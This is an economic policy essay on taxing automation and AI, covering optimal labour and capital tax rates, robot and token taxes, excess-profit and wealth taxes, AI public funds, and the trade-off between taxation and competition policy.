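Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the United States should cut its tax on labour to 18.2% and raise its tax on capital to 26.7%. In their model, a tax does less harm when it barely reduces the supply of labour or capital. They find that the supplies of labour and capital respond about equally to taxes, which would justify similar rates. But people who lose their jobs often earn less for the rest of their careers, so extra employment is worth more than the wages it pays, and this favours a lower tax on labour.

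If the government cannot change the main rates that far, they would add an automation tax on machines in tasks where people have the comparative advantage. With a tax of 10.15%, firms would automate such a task only if the machine saved more than 10.15%.

| | Labour tax | Capital tax | Automation tax | Employment | Labour share | Gain, as a rise in consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes in the 2010s | 25.5% | 10% | none | – | 56.0% | – |
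| Best taxes | 18.2% | 26.7% | none | +4.0% | 56.8% | 0.38% |
| Automation tax alone | 25.5% | 10% | 10.2% | +1.1% | 57.9% | 0.09% |
| Automation tax, lower capital tax | 25.5% | 8.4% | 12.9% | +1.6% | 58.4% | 0.14% |

A government that judged tax reforms by the labour share would choose the wrong one, because the reform that helps people most raises that share least. A higher tax on all capital leaves workers with fewer machines, and at the elasticity of substitution used here (0.5), this pushes capital's share back up.

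The result depends on how savers respond. In Albrecht's model, savers require the same return after tax, so workers pay. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that when savers keep 1% more of their return, they supply 0.65% more capital. Studies of wealth-tax reforms in Denmark, the Netherlands and Catalonia found responses of 0.2% to 0.65% over four to eight years. One of these studies implies a long-run response of up to 1.15% among the very wealthy, which would put the best capital tax below 26.7%. But at a response of 1%, the tax system would still favour capital too much.

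ITIF (2020), an American technology think tank, objected to a related proposal from MIT, arguing that higher taxes on machinery would significantly lower wage growth. Evidence from past tax breaks only partly supports this objection. Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato, whose results Acemoglu and colleagues summarise, found that investment rose by 3.3% more and employment by 2% more in American counties that benefited a lot from faster depreciation than in those that benefited little, but wages did not change.

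So cheaper machines do not always reduce employment where firms install them. The tax break also covered lorries and diggers, which need drivers, so the study does not isolate the effect of robots. It also compares counties, which does not show whether the extra jobs displaced jobs elsewhere, as they partly did when French firms bought robots.

### Robot taxes in practice

South Korea reduced a tax credit for companies that invested in automation, a change that news reports in 2017 described as the world's first robot tax. The credit had been worth 3% to 7% of the investment, depending on the size of the company, and the government cut it by up to two percentage points. For a company deciding whether to buy a machine, losing a 2% credit is much the same as paying a 2% tax. The cut was therefore within the 1% to 3.7% range that Costinot and Werning recommend for a robot tax, but it is too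 small to show what a 10% tax would do.

In February of the same year, the European Parliament called for common rules on robots but rejected a proposal to tax their owners to pay for retraining. One difficulty with such a tax is deciding what counts as a robot. A warehouse might replace ten packers with a robotic arm, a conveyor belt or better scheduling software, and a tax on the arm alone would encourage it to choose one of the others. The automation tax in the model avoids this problem only because the model assumes that the government knows which tasks a person could have done.

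### Taxing tokens and data centres

Recent American proposals mostly target the AI industry instead. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI products and automation, and names the businesses that would pay them. These businesses may pass the cost on to customers or workers. The next table compares the main options.

| Tax | Who hands over the money | How to avoid it | Likely effect on concentration |
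|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | Employers | Buy equipment that does not count as a robot | Lowers sales concentration if mainly large firms automate |
| AI tokens | AI companies or their customers | Run an open model on private computers | Favours expensive models and firms with their own computers |
| Chips and data centres | Data-centre owners, chip importers | Build in another state or country | Favours owners of existing capacity if only new capacity is taxable |
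| Excess profits | Very profitable companies | Move profits abroad or inflate costs | Depends on how the government defines "excess" |
| Wealth and inheritances | Rich households | Move away or undervalue private companies | Lowers ownership concentration, not sales concentration |
| Company shares, for a public fund | Existing shareholders | Keep valuable assets in a foreign company | Spreads ownership but may weaken competition |

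In August 2026, Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced a House bill to protect workers from mass unemployment caused by AI, according to Casar's office in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). The bill would place an excise tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, to pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*.

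A fixed charge per token would be hard to set because AI prices fall so fast. A tax of $1 per million tokens adds 10% to the price of a model that costs $10 per million. If the price of the same performance then falls 13-fold in a year, as Roodman estimates, the tax becomes 130% of the price. The fixed charge would also double the price of a $1 model while adding only 7% to a $15 one, which would protect the most expensive suppliers from cheaper competitors. A tax set as a percentage of the price avoids both problems. It also prevents developers from reducing their tax bill by fitting more text into each token.

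Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) mentions another idea among progressives, an excise tax on the energy that data centres use. Energy use is easier to verify than a count of tokens, and the tax would reach companies that run models for their own use. But it would also fall on data centres that store photographs or process bank payments, and companies could build new ones where the tax doesn't apply.

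### Taxing profits and fortunes

Some AI companies favour broader taxes on capital. Jackson and Kanik quote an April 2026 paper in which OpenAI suggested higher taxes on "capital gains at the top", on corporate income, or on sustained returns from AI. They also quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in 2025 that the response would "involve taxes on people like me", and perhaps on AI companies specifically. Neither statement includes a tax rate.

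A tax on pure profit would do less harm than one on the normal return, but the government has to decide how much profit counts as normal. During the Second World War, the United States taxed company profits above a baseline at rates that reached 95%. A company could set its baseline at 95% of its average profit from 1936 to 1939, or at a return of up to 8% on its capital. At its peak, the tax brought in more than a fifth of federal revenue.

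The same baselines would favour established companies today. Suppose one company earned $50 million a year before the tax began and now earns $60 million. Its baseline is $47.5 million, so at a 95% rate it pays about $12 million. A newcomer that also earns $60 million, but has $100 million of capital and no earlier profits, has a baseline of $8 million and pays about $49 million. AI developers would often resemble the newcomer, because they have short histories and much of their value comes from knowledge that accountants do not count as capital.

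A 95% rate also encourages waste, since each extra dollar a company spends on advertising or offices costs its owners only five cents. Wartime experience is a poor guide to how such a tax affects innovation, because governments bought much of the output and companies expected the tax to end with the war.

Taxes on personal fortunes reach owners wherever their companies make profits. Income taxes often miss these owners. An American founder owes no income tax on the rising value of shares until they are sold, and if the founder keeps them until death, the gain up to then is never taxed as income. A yearly wealth tax would apply whether or not the shares were sold, but rich people can move to avoid it. Acemoglu and colleagues report that in Switzerland, where cantons set their own rates, about a quarter of the response to wealth taxes came from people or capital moving between cantons.

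They also cite studies of estate taxes, in which people saved 0.09% to 0.16% more when the share of an estate they could pass on rose by 1%. This response is much smaller than in the studies of wealth taxes, which supports Trammell and Patel's view that taxing inheritances discourages saving less than taxing capital every year.

### Public funds

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed taking shares instead of money. His bill of June 2026 would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies and put the shares in a national fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). The fund would pay dividends to the public and finance housing and other needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). For scale, half of Nvidia's profit in the October quarter, shared equally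 among 340 million Americans, is about $96 each, or $384 a year at that rate.

Like any surprise tax, this levy could not discourage past investment, but investors might expect another. If they saw a 10% chance each year of losing half their shares, they would need a return of 10.5% in the other years to earn 5% on average. Korinek and Lockwood consider surprise taxes on existing capital impractical for this reason. They prefer that governments use tax revenue to acquire stakes, or that companies promise in advance to share exceptional profits. These promises, which they call windfall clauses, would bind only the companies that chose to make them.

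Norway and Alaska built their funds from oil. Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and invests the state's oil revenue abroad. The fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, and government withdrawals from it cover roughly a quarter of the national budget. Alaska's fund has paid a dividend to nearly every resident since 1982, and in 2025 the payment was $1,000. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had no effect on overall employment, though it raised the share of people working part-time by 1.8 percentage points. This is evidence that a modest dividend does not make people stop working, but it does not show how they would respond to one large enough to live on.

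Oil is also easier to tax than AI because it cannot leave the country. Norway can share in the profits of foreign AI companies by buying their stock, as its fund has done with Nvidia. But it pays the market price, which already includes the profits investors expect, so it earns an unusually high return only if the companies do better than expected. Sanders's levy would also give the public the expected profits, at the existing shareholders' expense.

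A government that owned half of every leading AI company would have mixed motives in enforcing competition law, because a price war between the companies would reduce the income of its own fund.

### Taxes or competition policy

*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) makes this conflict explicit. It models how productive AI must be before a government can afford to pay every American adult $12,000 a year from AI income, which costs 11% of gross domestic product. In the model, market power lowers that threshold because it creates pure profit for the government to share. If a 1% rise in price reduces sales by 1%, pure profit is 10% of output with ten equal suppliers, 20% with five and 50% with two.

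Nayebi warns that concentration can exclude new companies and make customers dependent on a few suppliers, and he does not conclude that monopoly is good. His model leaves out these harms, so it cannot be used to compare them with the extra revenue.

His numerical thresholds are unreliable. In the main case, AI has to become 5.6 times as productive as today's automation. Costs absorb 60% of the income from AI, and the government collects 14.5% of the rest. To raise 11% of GDP, income from AI would then have to be about 190% of GDP, which is impossible. The production function also implies that better AI reduces output when capital and labour stay the same. The argument that larger profits give a government more to tax does not depend on these numbers.

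Jackson and Kanik do include what the economy loses from monopoly. In the earlier example based on their model, AI raises total output from 100 to 125 under competition but only to 119 under monopoly. Suppose the government taxes the monopolist and the engineers just enough to keep replaceable workers at their original income of 50.

| | Replaceable workers | Engineers | Monopolist |
|---|---|---|---|
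| Competition | 50 | 75 | 0 |
| Monopoly, 50% profit tax | 50 | 63 | 6 |
| Monopoly, no profit tax | 50 | 57 | 12 |

Competition leaves more to share, but only redistribution protects the replaceable workers, who would otherwise receive 25. A profit tax cannot always pay for that protection. When AI is just good enough to use, the monopolist earns a small margin on few sales, so its profit is tiny, but the wages of all replaceable workers have already begun to fall. In Jackson and Kanik's simulation, profits cover the workers' losses only once AI reaches about 5.9 times the productivity at which firms start using it.

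In their model, a price cap at the competitive level would bring output back to 125. They assume that a 100% profit tax would do the same, but this is doubtful because a company that keeps none of its profit has no reason to choose that output over any other. They also leave open whether the prospect of monopoly profit speeds up AI development.

Competition policy can be expensive where large fixed costs caused the concentration. If a developer spends $2 billion training each model and a court splits it into three rivals, the industry may spend $6 billion to do the same work. Requiring the developer to sell access to competitors on fair terms would avoid that duplication, but a regulator would have to decide which terms are fair.

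The choice between taxing profits and increasing competition also matters for other countries. If the United States taxes an American AI company's profits, the US government collects the revenue, and customers in Kenya or Portugal pay the same price as before. If competition lowers the price, those customers gain too. Their own governments could tax payments to the foreign supplier, but a supplier with market power might pass much of that tax on to the customers the tax was meant to help.
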